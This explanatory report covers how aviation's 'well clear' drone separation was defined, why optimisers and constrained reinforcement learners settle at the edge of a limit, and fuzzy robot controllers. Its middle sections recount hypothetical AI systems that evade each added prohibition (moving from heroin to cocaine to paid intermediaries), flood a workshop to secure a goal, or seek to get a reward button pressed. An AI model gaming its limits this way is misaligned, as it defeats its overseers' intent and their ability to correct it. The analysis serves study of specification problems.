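An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, so it needs equipment that detects them and keeps it away from them. Its designers can't test that equipment until somebody says which encounters count as failures.

A workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first defined "well clear" in words, as keeping a safe distance so that nobody has to begin an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Weibel and colleagues found this definition hard to apply. The timing of an emergency manoeuvre depends on the collision-avoidance equipment and the pilot, so the meaning of "well clear" could change whenever a manufacturer released a new system.

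They proposed treating the phrase as a separation standard instead. In aviation, a separation standard is the smallest displacement from a hazard that keeps the risk of collision acceptable. The displacement need not be a plain distance, and it can differ by direction. They then had to calculate the risk at each position.

### Ten million simulated encounters

Weibel and colleagues generated ten million pairs of flight paths from a statistical model built on a year of US radar data. The data covered aircraft flying under visual rules, without direction from air traffic control. In each pair, one aircraft started at the centre of an imaginary cylinder with a radius of 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) and a height of 2,000 feet. The other started on the cylinder's surface. Both then flew on as if neither pilot had seen the other.

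For each pair, they recorded every relative position the aircraft passed through, and whether the encounter ever became a near mid-air collision. By the usual definition, that happens when two aircraft pass less than 500 feet (150 m) apart horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. They then calculated the risk at each position:

risk at a position = pairs that passed through it and had a near collision ÷ all pairs that passed through it.

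If only two pairs of aircraft passed through a position and one pair had a near collision, the risk there would be 50%. The risk was 10% when the other aircraft was 4,000 feet directly ahead at the same altitude.

Joining the positions with equal risk produces contours around the aircraft. The 5% contour is roughly acorn-shaped, reaching about 8,000 feet (2.4 km) ahead and 3,000 feet to each side and behind. It extends farther ahead because most distant traffic that ends in conflict approaches head-on. Weibel and colleagues proposed this contour as a preliminary boundary for "well clear", with limits of 300 feet above and below.

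A 5% risk here means that, of the pairs of aircraft that reach the boundary, about one in twenty would come dangerously close if neither took action, not that one flight in twenty nearly ends in a collision. This is a sensible measure for deciding when to start turning, since a pilot turns when staying on course looks too risky.

The calculation leaves out some things a pilot might have in mind. Weibel and colleagues mention wake turbulence, which can endanger a following aircraft without any collision. They also drew both flight paths from existing traffic, so an unmanned aircraft that flies much more slowly or climbs faster could face different risks.

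### The risk level as a decision

Directly ahead, the 10% contour lies at 4,000 feet and the 5% contour at 8,000. A regulator who accepted 10% would therefore have halved the distance to the boundary in that direction without changing the simulation or the wording of the flight rules. The term "well clear" is too vague to rule out 10%.

Weibel and colleagues say they chose 5% because it was the lowest level at which their ten million pairs gave usable results in every direction. The 1% contour would have needed more computing time. They left choosing the proper level to later work, which could set it as part of an overall safety target that also counts the other protections against a collision.

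The method still helped by basing the distance that counts as "well clear" on the chance of a near collision that should start a turn. Safety engineers can debate that chance using accident rates, equipment failures and comparisons with piloted aircraft, whereas the distance alone is hard to argue about except by appeal to experience. The method also gives a reason for a boundary that reaches farther ahead than behind. But somebody has to choose the chance that should start a turn before anyone can calculate the distance.

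### The US standard of 2017

*Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Thipphavong, Cone and Lee, 2017) describes how the US definition was chosen. NASA, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory compared several candidate definitions, partly by collision risk, in work coordinated by a research panel. The panel recommended one to the FAA and to a committee of RTCA, an organisation that writes aviation standards, and the parties agreed on a definition after further comments.

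An unmanned aircraft loses "well clear" when three conditions hold at the same moment:

- The two aircraft are within 450 feet (137 m) of each other in altitude.
- If both kept their present speed and direction, they would pass within 4,000 feet (1.2 km) of each other horizontally.
- A time measure called modified tau is no more than 35 seconds.

Plain tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. It estimates the time until they are closest. Thipphavong and colleagues explain that tau can look safe even when two aircraft are dangerously close. Two aircraft flying side by side, 1,000 feet apart and closing at 10 feet per second, have a tau of 100 seconds, but a sudden turn by either one would leave almost no time to react.

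Modified tau adds a minimum distance. If *r* is the horizontal distance in feet and *c* is the closing speed in feet per second, then

modified tau = (*r*² − 4,000²) ÷ (*r* × *c*) when *r* is more than 4,000,

and it is 0 whenever *r* is 4,000 or less. The side-by-side aircraft therefore meet the time condition however slowly they converge.

In a head-on encounter at a closing speed of 400 feet per second (237 knots), modified tau falls to 35 seconds when the aircraft are about 15,100 feet apart. If they are at the same altitude, they lose "well clear" at that point, far beyond the 4,000-foot figure. If their courses would take them past each other 4,100 feet apart, they don't lose it.

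All three conditions must hold, so an aircraft can escape the definition by avoiding any one of them. One that flies directly over another with 460 feet between them stays "well clear" throughout. A pilot might disagree, since the rule specifically mentions passing over.

The word that joins two conditions can matter as much as the numbers. Thipphavong and colleagues worked on a related boundary, inside which the guidance for an unmanned aircraft may suggest at most a slight climb or descent. This limit was meant to avoid conflicts with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which orders the crews of piloted aircraft to climb or descend in an emergency. The draft joined two vertical conditions with "and", but experts found that the resulting region missed some cases in which TCAS might give an order. The committee accepted a version that used "or" and replaced the predicted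 vertical separation with the current one.

The well-clear limits of 4,000 feet and 35 seconds are also partly a compromise with systems already in service. According to Hardy and colleagues, the region had to be large enough that aircraft would not set off TCAS orders, yet small enough not to interfere with air traffic controllers.

### Other limits for other aircraft

A larger region also requires sensors with longer range. Hardy and colleagues simulated an unmanned aircraft turning away from an approaching aircraft flying at 170 knots, and varied the region's limits. Under the 2017 definition, the unmanned aircraft had to start its turn at least 3.38 nautical miles away, even at the most favourable speed. With a limit of 1,500 feet and no time allowance, 1.52 nautical miles was enough. Small unmanned aircraft may be unable to carry a radar with enough range for the larger region.

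The case for the larger region is also weaker when the other aircraft has no transponder, the device that reports its position. TCAS can't detect such an aircraft, so there are no TCAS orders for the larger region to prevent. Chen, Gill and colleagues evaluated four smaller candidates for these encounters in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*. The table shows the risks if neither aircraft takes avoiding action.

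| Definition | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Time limit | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 standard | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s | not given |
| Candidate 1 | 2,000 ft | 450 ft | 15 s | 5% |
| Candidate 2 | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | 0 s | 5% |
| Candidate 3 | 1,500 ft | 450 ft | 15 s | 7% |
| Candidate 4 | 2,500 ft | 450 ft | 25 s | 3.5–4% |

Chen and colleagues call 5% "desirable", 7% "risky" and the lowest level "safer". They therefore treat 5% as a goal, although Weibel and colleagues had used it because their simulation went no lower. There may be good reasons for that goal, but they would have to concern how much danger is acceptable, which the term "well clear" does not specify.

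Agreeing on a risk level does not settle the boundary, because the 2,000-foot and 2,200-foot candidates have the same risk but different shapes. The 2,200-foot candidate has a time limit of 0 seconds, so its time condition holds only inside 2,200 feet and its region does not grow with closing speed. This candidate is simpler, but the 2,000-foot candidate lets an aircraft wait longer before it turns.

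In simulations of a million encounters for each of two groups of unmanned aircraft, Chen and colleagues found that all four candidates were comparably safe. For the smaller aircraft, near-collision rates did not differ significantly even between the candidates and the much larger 2017 region. The simulated sensors made no errors, so the candidates might differ more with real equipment. The researchers preferred the 2,200-foot version because of when and how often it produced alerts, not because it was safer, so convenience played a large part in the choice.

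### What pilots marked as "well clear"

In *Well Clear*, Ott (2014) had seventeen airline transport pilots and seventeen less experienced private pilots each watch 64 short encounters on a cockpit traffic display. In each encounter, another aircraft approached on a collision course from one of eight directions, and the pilot clicked when it crossed what they considered the boundary of "well clear".

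For aircraft approaching head-on, the pilots put the boundary at an average distance of 34,000 to 38,000 feet (10 to 12 km), depending on the conditions. For aircraft approaching from behind, the average was about 15,000 to 17,000 feet. These distances are more than four times those on the 5% contour that Weibel and colleagues proposed.

The 2017 standard comes closer to the pilots' judgments when aircraft meet head-on at high speed. At a closing speed of 500 knots, its time condition takes effect at about 30,000 feet. For an aircraft closing from behind at 50 knots, it takes effect at only about 5,700 feet, roughly a third of the distance the pilots marked. Ott concluded that pilots think of the boundary mainly as a time for aircraft ahead and as a distance for aircraft behind. A definition with both a time limit and a minimum distance therefore uses both of the pilots' measures, even where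 its thresholds differ from theirs.

The pilots' answers varied widely. In the head-on encounters, the standard deviations were above 21,000 feet, so some pilots must have clicked at several times the distance that others did. The private pilots tended to want more room than the airline pilots, although Ott warns that the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The pilots also marked slightly shorter distances when the display showed eight other aircraft in the background instead of four. The evidence for this effect is weak, but the effect resembles the earlier finding that a third object changes how people rate "near".

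The experiment probably exaggerates the distances somewhat. The pilots had no view out the window and no aircraft to fly, and they knew that one aircraft in each trial was heading straight for them. A pilot with other work to do might not notice the same aircraft until it was much closer. Still, the results give little support to the idea that the boundary in the standard was simply one that pilots already shared.

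### Unfinished definitions and simulated pilots

The limits above date from 2017 and shouldn't be taken as the complete current rules. RTCA was already working on an extension to more kinds of unmanned aircraft when Chen and colleagues tested their candidates. For small drones, ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, an undated project description from a university research alliance, reports that industry standards have proposed separation distances. Simulations in which no aircraft takes avoiding action often support those distances, but nobody had yet assessed the distances as a whole against the right-of-way rules, the limits of sensors or the reactions of other pilots. The project also plans to assess smaller distances for encounters between two drones.

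A published boundary can also influence how aircraft fly. Chen and colleagues simulated a remote pilot who always chose the smallest change of heading that the guidance system suggested. To protect against sensor errors and unexpected turns, the system calculated its suggestions with a horizontal limit 1.52 times the official one, so the smallest turn just cleared the enlarged region. They used the smallest-turn rule to make the candidates comparable, and people in earlier experiments had varied more in their choices, so the rule is not evidence that real aircraft pass just outside the boundary. An optimiser would behave the same way if it had to respect a limit and lost points for every degree of turn.

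## Why an optimiser settles at the edge of a threshold

The simulated remote pilot passed just outside the enlarged region because it always chose the smallest turn. A route planner passes close to the edge of a pit in much the same way, and a small example shows how much it gains.

Suppose a robot must travel from 10 metres west of a round pit's centre to 10 metres east of it. The engineer has coded "keep away from the pit" as "stay at least *r* metres from its centre", with *r* larger than the pit's own radius. The planner returns the shortest path that meets this condition.

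That path has the shape of a string pulled tight around a post of radius *r*. It runs straight until it touches the circle, follows the circle for a short way and then runs straight to the goal. By Pythagoras's theorem, each straight part is √(100 − *r*²) metres long. The curved part spans an angle of 2·arcsin(*r*/10) radians, where arcsin gives the angle that has a particular sine, and its length is *r* times that angle. The whole path therefore has length

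L(*r*) = 2√(100 − *r*²) + 2*r*·arcsin(*r*/10).

If the engineer raises the limit slightly, the path grows at a rate of 2·arcsin(*r*/10) metres for each metre of clearance.

| Required distance from the centre | Shortest path | Extra travel per extra metre of clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 20.40 m | 0.40 m |
| 3 m | 20.91 m | 0.61 m |
| 4 m | 21.62 m | 0.82 m |
| 5 m | 22.56 m | 1.05 m |

If people call a robot clearly "away" from the pit only at 3 metres or more from the centre, a 2-metre rule also allows paths that come within 2 to 3 metres of it. This slack can shorten the trip by up to 0.51 metres, and the robot gets the full saving by touching the 2-metre circle. It then travels about 5.3 metres of its route within 3 metres of the centre.

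The closer route shortens the trip by only about 2.4%, but the planner's objective contains only the path's length and the threshold test, so the planner would have taken that route even if it were just a millimetre shorter.

### The price of an extra metre

The same result follows from a standard method in optimisation, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Let *c* be the closest the robot comes to the centre. The planner wants the smallest L(*c*) for which *c* is at least *r*. Lagrange's method puts a price on clearance, called the multiplier and written λ (lambda), and looks for the smallest value of

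L(*c*) − λ(*c* − *r*).

The second term charges the robot for falling short of the limit and credits it for exceeding it. At the best permitted path, three conditions hold:

- The extra travel per extra metre of clearance, 2·arcsin(*c*/10), equals λ.
- λ is zero or more.
- λ × (*c* − *r*) = 0.

By the third condition, either the multiplier is zero or the robot is at the limit. More clearance always adds some travel here, so the multiplier is above zero by the first condition. The robot must therefore be at the limit, with *c* = *r*.

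With a 2-metre rule the multiplier is 0.40, so raising the limit by one centimetre would add about 4 millimetres to the trip. The multiplier depends only on the distance the detour adds, not on how dangerous the pit is. A puddle and a mine shaft of the same width would have the same multiplier.

If the pit lay 4 metres north of the straight line between start and goal, the robot could drive straight past it, so the 2-metre rule would not lengthen its route and the multiplier would be zero. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states the general rule that a positive multiplier means the constraint is tight at the optimum, while a zero multiplier means the best solution meets it with some "slack". In optimisation texts, "slack" means unused room inside a limit, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in this report.

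### Small errors on a boundary path

A robot never follows its planned path exactly. The plan runs along the 2-metre circle for about 0.8 metres. If the robot is equally likely to drift a little to either side, then at any moment on that stretch it is as likely to be inside the limit as outside. Over five independent moments, the chance of at least one breach is 97%. Better steering makes each breach smaller but no less likely.

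A shallow breach may not matter, since the engineer could just as easily have written 1.98 metres. It matters if any breach counts as a failure, or if the engineer set the limit at the distance where harm begins. In those cases the robot needs a margin, and a later section discusses its size.

Errors in the map are worse, because they affect which route the planner chooses. Suppose the map places the pit 20 centimetres too far north. Passing to the south then looks shorter, so the robot goes south, clears the mapped centre by 2 metres and passes 1.8 metres from the real one. If the map had placed the pit 20 centimetres too far south, the robot would have gone north, with the same result. Either way, the robot chooses the side where the pit is closer than the map shows, so the errors don't average out over many trips.

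### An objective with no upper limit

The robot stops at the edge because it gains nothing by going past the limit. Some objectives have no such limit. The best-known spatial example is in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007).

In his story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are outside in a wheelchair. You own an Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until it gets the outcome you specified. It can't understand English, so you identify your mother with a photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which very quickly increases her distance from the centre.

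Forbidding explosions does not make the wish safe. In Yudkowsky's version, your mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck, which still satisfies the wish to get her out of the building. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can list in advance every consideration that might matter.

The objective in the story has two faults. It makes a wrong-quantity error, since you wanted your mother alive and her distance from the building is a poor measure of that. It also rewards distance without limit, so a body thrown 200 metres scores higher than a living woman on the pavement. Correcting the second fault would not correct the first.

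Some commenters on the essay argue that correcting the second would change the ending. In the story, the device multiplies each outcome's original probability by the chance that the outcome avoids a reset. Suppose a rescue had one chance in ten and a fatal explosion one in 100,000, and either would leave your mother more than 100 metres away. If the device never resets once she is beyond 100 metres, neither outcome triggers a reset, and the rescue remains 10,000 times as likely as the explosion.

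One commenter proposed, roughly, that the device should not reset if she is more than 100 metres away after 20 minutes, and should have a 99.9% chance of resetting otherwise. With the figures above, she would be out in about 99% of cases, nearly always through a rescue. The time limit matters as much as the distance. The same commenter expected something strange if the device checked after 5 seconds instead of 20 minutes, presumably because a blast might throw someone 100 metres in that time, but no firefighter could carry them that far.

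Other commenters objected that the device draws on what physics makes likely, which may differ greatly from what people expect. If nobody was on the way to help, a rescue within minutes might need a more improbable disturbance than an explosion would. This objection seems right, so the reply only works for wishes that had a reasonable chance of coming true in an ordinary way. A cut-off also doesn't help your mother if firefighters carry out her dead body, because her body would still end up 100 metres away.

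In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that a superintelligent machine would struggle to understand or predict human values. He pointed out that the device in the story is not an AI. He said the essay is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much one would have to get a machine to want. A machine could predict that the explosion would horrify you and still have an objective that counts only distance.

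### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky later named the general pattern in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016. He proposes that for most objectives people might write or teach, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme of what is possible and looks to us like a strange example of what we asked for, or no example at all. He presents this as a hypothesis about advanced agents and expects the problem to remain after most simple fixes.

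Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts faces, the best plan makes as many as possible, and smaller faces leave room for more. The objective doesn't specify a size, so nothing stops the machine from choosing the smallest size that still counts.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yudkowsky cites, makes the more general point that a system optimising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. In the yard, the engineer has specified clearance and path length. If they asked for the shortest travel time instead and said nothing about speed, the robot would pass 2 metres from the pit as fast as its motors allow. Russell's point applies only to features that affect the score. The robot has no reason to do anything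 extreme with its headlights if they don't change how soon it arrives.

An optimiser systematically chooses the highest-scoring reading that fits the objective, which makes an extreme result different from an ordinary misunderstanding. A person who mishears "away from the pit" could err in any direction, and many of those mistakes would be harmless.

A yes-or-no goal does not necessarily prevent this, because a machine can always try to make a "yes" more certain, even though no outcome can score higher. Yudkowsky considers a machine that gets 1 if it puts at least four buckets of water in a cauldron and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might succeed with a probability of 99.9%, but the machine could raise that to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong, flooding the workshop in the process.

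The same pressure can also push the robot away from an edge, as in the pit example. If the robot scores 1 for arriving without coming within 2 metres of the pit, and there is no penalty for travel, it will go round by the fence, or further, because each extra metre from the pit makes a breach slightly less likely. If it followed the 2-metre circle, small errors would often lose it the point. A threshold test therefore produces a path at the edge only when the objective also penalises staying clear.

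Yudkowsky also considers a satisficer, a machine that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success without looking for a better one. Flooding the workshop passes that test too. Whether the machine floods it depends on how it generates plans. If one part of the program is built to select plans that take up little disk space, and "keep pouring" is the shortest plan to write down, that part may select the flood before the acceptance test runs. This is a fair warning, but it depends on details of the program that nobody has described. A satisficer that checks human drivers' past routes one by one and stops at the first acceptable route would usually choose an ordinary one.

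### Nearest unblocked strategy

When a manager sees the robot skirting the pit at 2 metres, the obvious response is to add another rule. But according to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if designers forbid the plan a system rates highest, the next-best plan may be the most similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover.

The entry's main example is an AI that aims to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it looks for a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs, and it plans to pay people to do so, and later to run an advertising campaign. After each repair, the system behaves well until it can consider something the programmers had not thought to forbid.

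The robot on the 2-metre circle is the simplest case of this. The engineer forbade all paths that come within 2 metres of the pit, and the planner returned the closest one still allowed. If the engineer raises the limit to 2.5 metres, the robot will move to 2.5. At 3 metres, every allowed path is clearly "away" from the pit, so the manager has no more complaints and the engineer can stop raising the limit.

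The repairs end because only one quantity was at fault and the engineer could measure it. Arbital makes a similar point with noughts and crosses. A designer who forbids a program to play in the centre can check every other square and confirm that none can substitute for the centre. The problem recurs when the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the designers can't describe every alternative, and they have no exact definition of what they value. If the manager's real worry is that the robot might slide into the pit, distance is the wrong quantity, and the manager might need a long series of repairs for mud, slope, speed and so on.

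The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the entry, agreed that penalising bad solutions one at a time looks "totally doomed". He took this as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicitly written goal, and he expected that reasonable designers wouldn't. The entry's author suspected that other designs would also maximise something at some stage. Neither offered evidence about real systems, and their disagreement was partly about what engineers would choose to build.

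Another possible remedy is to have the system learn from the repairs. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one. The post suggests the robot should treat each prohibition as an example and work out the general rule, which is presumably not to break vases. One commenter argued that this is promising because learning systems tend to find simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule isn't always the intended one. If a person rewards a machine by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a simple rule that fits all the evidence.

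### Learners with a cost budget

The planner works out its route from a map, whereas a reinforcement learning program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Researchers have measured how such programs behave under a limit. The program receives a reward for its task and a separate cost for anything unsafe, and its average cost per attempt, or episode, must stay within the limit.

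*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes an early set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released for this purpose. In one group of tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals across a floor marked with circular hazards. The researchers replaced "avoid the hazards" with a numerical limit, which allowed the robot to be inside a hazard for an average of at most 25 of the 1,000 time steps in an episode.

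Many of these learners use a Lagrange multiplier but find its value by trial and error. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) compares the multiplier to a fine. If a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision, reckless driving may be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the program raises the fine until the car meets it. Lagrangian methods also lower the fine when the car has fewer collisions than allowed, which gradually removes any reason for extra caution.

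Ray and colleagues defend using a threshold by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That may be true of a crane's load limit, but it is less convincing for "keep away from the pit", where nothing particular changes at 2 metres. In Ray and colleagues' own tasks, too, 24 steps in a hazard are presumably a little safer than 25.

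In the 2019 tests, learners with an adjustable penalty stayed roughly within the limit. The researchers scored each method by how far it exceeded the limit, with 1.0 for a learner that ignored it. Two such methods, both Lagrangian, averaged 0.026 and 0.018 over 18 tasks, while a rival method, Constrained Policy Optimization, averaged 0.593. The score doesn't measure how far a learner stayed below the limit, so we can't use it to tell how close to the limit the learners with low scores were.

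Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every behaviour that would earn the most reward without a limit exceeds the budget, then every behaviour that earns the most reward within the budget uses all of it.

The proof works by mixing permitted behaviour with forbidden behaviour. Suppose careful driving earns 20 points at a cost of 15, and reckless driving earns 30 points at a cost of 115. With a budget of 25, a robot can't always drive recklessly. But if it does so in one episode out of ten, its average cost is exactly 25 and it earns an average of 21 points, which beats careful driving. As long as some budget remains, the robot can earn more by driving recklessly slightly more often.

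The example also shows what an average limit permits. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) criticises such limits because the best solution may combine rare catastrophic behaviour with too much caution the rest of the time. The paper compares learners under a limit on average cost with learners under a stricter limit, which counts only the cost above the budget in each episode, so low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones. The table gives results for a simulated car that drives to goals among hazards, with a budget of 25.

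| Limit applies to | Trained for | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average cost | many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% |
| average cost | this budget only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| cost above the budget | many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |
| cost above the budget | this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

Under the average limit, the learners used 84% to 98% of the budget and exceeded it in about a third of episodes. The learner trained for many budgets had an average cost of 46 in the episodes where it exceeded the budget. The stricter limit cut this learner's average cost by more than half but its reward by only 2%, so on this task most of the last 13 units of cost added very little reward.

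The learner under the stricter limit can also follow different budgets without retraining, which shows how the reward given up for safety changes with the budget. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires raised its budget from 0 to 5, the car's reward rose from 26.2 to 30.1, or about 0.8 points per unit of budget. From 15 to 25, it rose from 32.2 to 33.3, or about 0.1 points per unit. They note that larger budgets let robots take more direct paths to their goals, much as a smaller *r* does in the pit example.

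Their running tasks, where cost arises above a speed limit, are harder to explain. In most of them, the robots' costs closely matched the budget. The robots ran too fast at the start, used up the budget and then slowed down. Yet larger budgets barely improved the reward, and in three tasks sometimes lowered it. The researchers suggest that the change of speed made the robots unstable. So a learner may use up its budget even when it gains nothing, perhaps because speeding seemed to increase the reward early in training.

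Other learners stay well below the cost limit. Fan and colleagues tested three methods on one navigation task. Theirs kept the cost near the limit and earned the most reward, while the other two settled well below it. The researchers report the distance from the limit and treat a smaller distance as better. But if the limit is a rough substitute for "avoid the hazards", the person who set it might prefer the other two methods.

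When a robot's cost is below the limit, one part of each update in their method pushes the cost up towards it. Under the assumptions of their proof, the cost reaches the limit whether or not a higher cost helps, so an engineer should use the method only after checking that the limit restricts the task.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face unfamiliar tasks and see how much of their budget remains. The agents learn by imitating a teacher program, which explores more when it has more budget left. In the running tasks, the teacher moves at the fastest speed the budget allows, so the agents' examples include deliberate use of the budget.

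Kwon and colleagues add a multiplier that starts at zero. After each episode, it rises if the agent exceeded its cost budget and falls, though never below zero, if the agent stayed under it. Agents with this multiplier had a lower average cost than those without it in all five environments, and a lower average final reward in four. The method doesn't guarantee that an agent meets its budget, partly because it predicts only the cost of the next step. A robot that takes a low-cost step towards a cluster of hazards may have no low-cost step available afterwards.

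### When an optimiser stays away from the edge

The results above include several exceptions to edge-seeking, and an engineer can check for most of them before a robot moves. The simplest is a limit that doesn't restrict the robot, as when it must avoid a pit that is already far enough from the direct route. In one of Moghimi and Ávila Pires's tasks, a robot drives in a circle. The learner under the stricter limit used 5 of its 25 units and earned about as much reward as learners that used five times as many.

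A robot may also stay well clear of the threshold because none of its available routes runs close to it. If a yard has only two lanes, at 1.5 and 4 metres from the pit, a robot required to stay at least 2 metres away will take the 4-metre lane. This extra margin disappears if someone later gives the robot a finer map or lets it leave the lanes, even though the rule is unchanged.

A weak optimiser may stop early, as the two rival methods did in the test by Fan and colleagues. A program that imitates human drivers may stay as far from the pit as they do, because it copies their habits and does not search for the shortest path. Neither is a dependable safeguard, because engineers usually try to improve a weak optimiser, and training an imitator further on a score for short trips rewards it for moving closer to the pit.

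Finally, the engineer can penalise breaches heavily. If the robot takes its own steering errors into account, its best path then stays further from the pit than the limit requires, by a margin that depends on those errors. The engineer can also add a graded penalty that rises as the robot approaches the pit, which gives it a reason to stay further out even where the rule would let it come closer.

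## Graded tests: fuzzy controllers and fuzzy goals

To penalise a robot more as it nears the pit, an engineer first needs a rule that turns distances into grades. Suppose the engineer decides that a robot 1 metre or less from the pit's centre is not "away" from it at all, that a robot at 3 metres or more clearly is, and that the grade rises evenly in between. For a distance of *d* metres between 1 and 3,

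grade of "away" = (*d* − 1) ÷ 2.

A robot at 2 metres gets 0.5, and one at 2.5 metres gets 0.75. A rule like this is called a membership function. It grades how well a word applies to each case, from 0 to 1. The idea comes from Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets, in which a thing can partly belong to a set. A threshold test is a membership function whose only grades are 0 and 1.

With a graded test, the engineer has to choose two distances instead of one, and the shape of the line between them, but small mistakes do less damage. If the 3-metre distance should have been 3.1 metres, no grade is wrong by more than 0.05. With a single cut-off set at 2 metres that should have been 2.1, every robot between 2 and 2.1 metres away gets the wrong verdict.

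A grade is not a probability, since "away" still has grade 0.5 even if the engineer knows to the millimetre that the robot is 2 metres from the centre. Saffiotti (1997), in *The uses of fuzzy logic in autonomous robot navigation*, recommends probability theory where the uncertainty comes from a random process and good estimates exist. He also admits that a membership grade has no agreed practical meaning comparable to that of a probability, which is also a problem for degree theories of truth.

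### A fuzzy controller, step by step

In robotics, engineers first used membership functions mainly in controllers, which are programs that read the sensors and issue a command many times a minute. A fuzzy controller works from if-then rules written in ordinary words. Suppose a robot has two:

- If the obstacle ahead is close and the left side is clear, turn 40° left.
- If the obstacle ahead is not close, steer for the goal.

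The obstacle is 1.6 metres ahead, and the goal lies 10° to the right.

1. Grade the inputs. "Close" has grade 1 up to 1 metre and falls evenly to 0 at 3 metres, so its grade here is 0.7. "Not" subtracts the grade from 1, which gives "not close" 0.3. There is a chair some way off to the left, so "clear" has grade 0.9.
2. Fire the rules. "And" takes the lower of the two grades, so the turning rule fires with strength 0.7. The steering rule fires with strength 0.3.
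3. Combine the results. The controller keeps both recommendations and weights each by its rule's strength.
4. Convert them to one command. The weighted average is (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3), which is a turn of 25° to the left.

At 1.5 metres, the same calculation gives 27.5°. If the engineer had used a 2-metre threshold for "close", the robot would have swung from 10° right to 40° left on crossing it, and a fluctuating sensor reading could have made it jerk back and forth. In a fuller version of the method, each rule grades every possible turn instead of naming one. The controller merges these grades into a single curve and usually chooses the turn at the curve's centre of gravity.

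Saffiotti credits the robustness of fuzzy controllers to this interpolation, which makes similar inputs produce similar actions. Designers can also write the rules without a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, but then they can't prove that the robot will behave as intended and have to rely on testing.

The number of rules can also become unmanageable. If every combination of inputs needs its own rule, a robot with 24 sonar sensors and three words for each reading needs 3²⁴ rules, or more than 280 billion. *Real-World Robot Navigation Using Fuzzy Reaction and Deliberation* (Kaminka, 1997) describes an office robot with 24 sonars that used fewer than 100. A preliminary step identified which sonar currently faced forward. Most of the remaining rules tested a single reading, and the averaging step reconciled them. Kaminka warns that such coarse rules may not suit a task that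 needs intricate behaviour.

### Flakey, and where blending fails

Flakey was a mobile robot built at SRI International, a research institute in California. Saffiotti, Helft and colleagues describe in *A Fuzzy Controller for Flakey, the Robot* how it pursued several goals at once. Each goal had a function that graded how desirable each action was in the current situation. The controller blended these functions, giving weight to "follow the corridor" when Flakey was near the corridor and to "cross the door" when it was close to the door. Using only a rough map, Flakey planned and carried out trips through an ordinary office during working hours.

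In July 1992, Flakey came second in the first robot competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. One judge called it the "Only robot I felt I could sit or lie down in front of", and then did so. According to Saffiotti, the winner, unlike Flakey, needed some changes to its environment. The judge's confidence is slight evidence of safety, but it fits the smooth, predictable movement that blending ought to produce.

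The order of the steps matters when two goals disagree. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead, and two goals grade three possible turns:

| Turn | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° left | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| straight on | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 30° right | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If the controller averages each goal's highest-graded turn, 30° left and 30° right cancel out and the robot drives into the obstacle. It turns right if it combines the grades before choosing. Saffiotti uses this kind of case to argue for combining preferences instead of decisions, because a single decision leaves out how good the alternatives are.

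Combining the grades first doesn't always help. If the goal lies directly behind the obstacle, left and right may both end up with a grade of 0.6 and straight on with 0. The centre of gravity of these grades is straight on, towards the obstacle. Saffiotti surveys several repairs that designers have tried. Some changed the final averaging step. Flakey's designers relied on whoever wrote the rules to make sure that no behaviour produced two peaks, and another group had the designer choose the dominant behaviour in advance. One team allowed the bad command but reported it to a planning program that could break the tie. In 1997, Saffiotti thought that nobody yet had a general way to tell when a controller should average two commands and when it should choose between them.

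### Elkan's critique and the replies

By the early 1990s, some camcorders and car transmissions used fuzzy controllers, but critics still disputed the logic behind them. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1994) tried to explain how the controllers could succeed while their logic was still in dispute. The journal printed his article with replies from many of the field's leading researchers.

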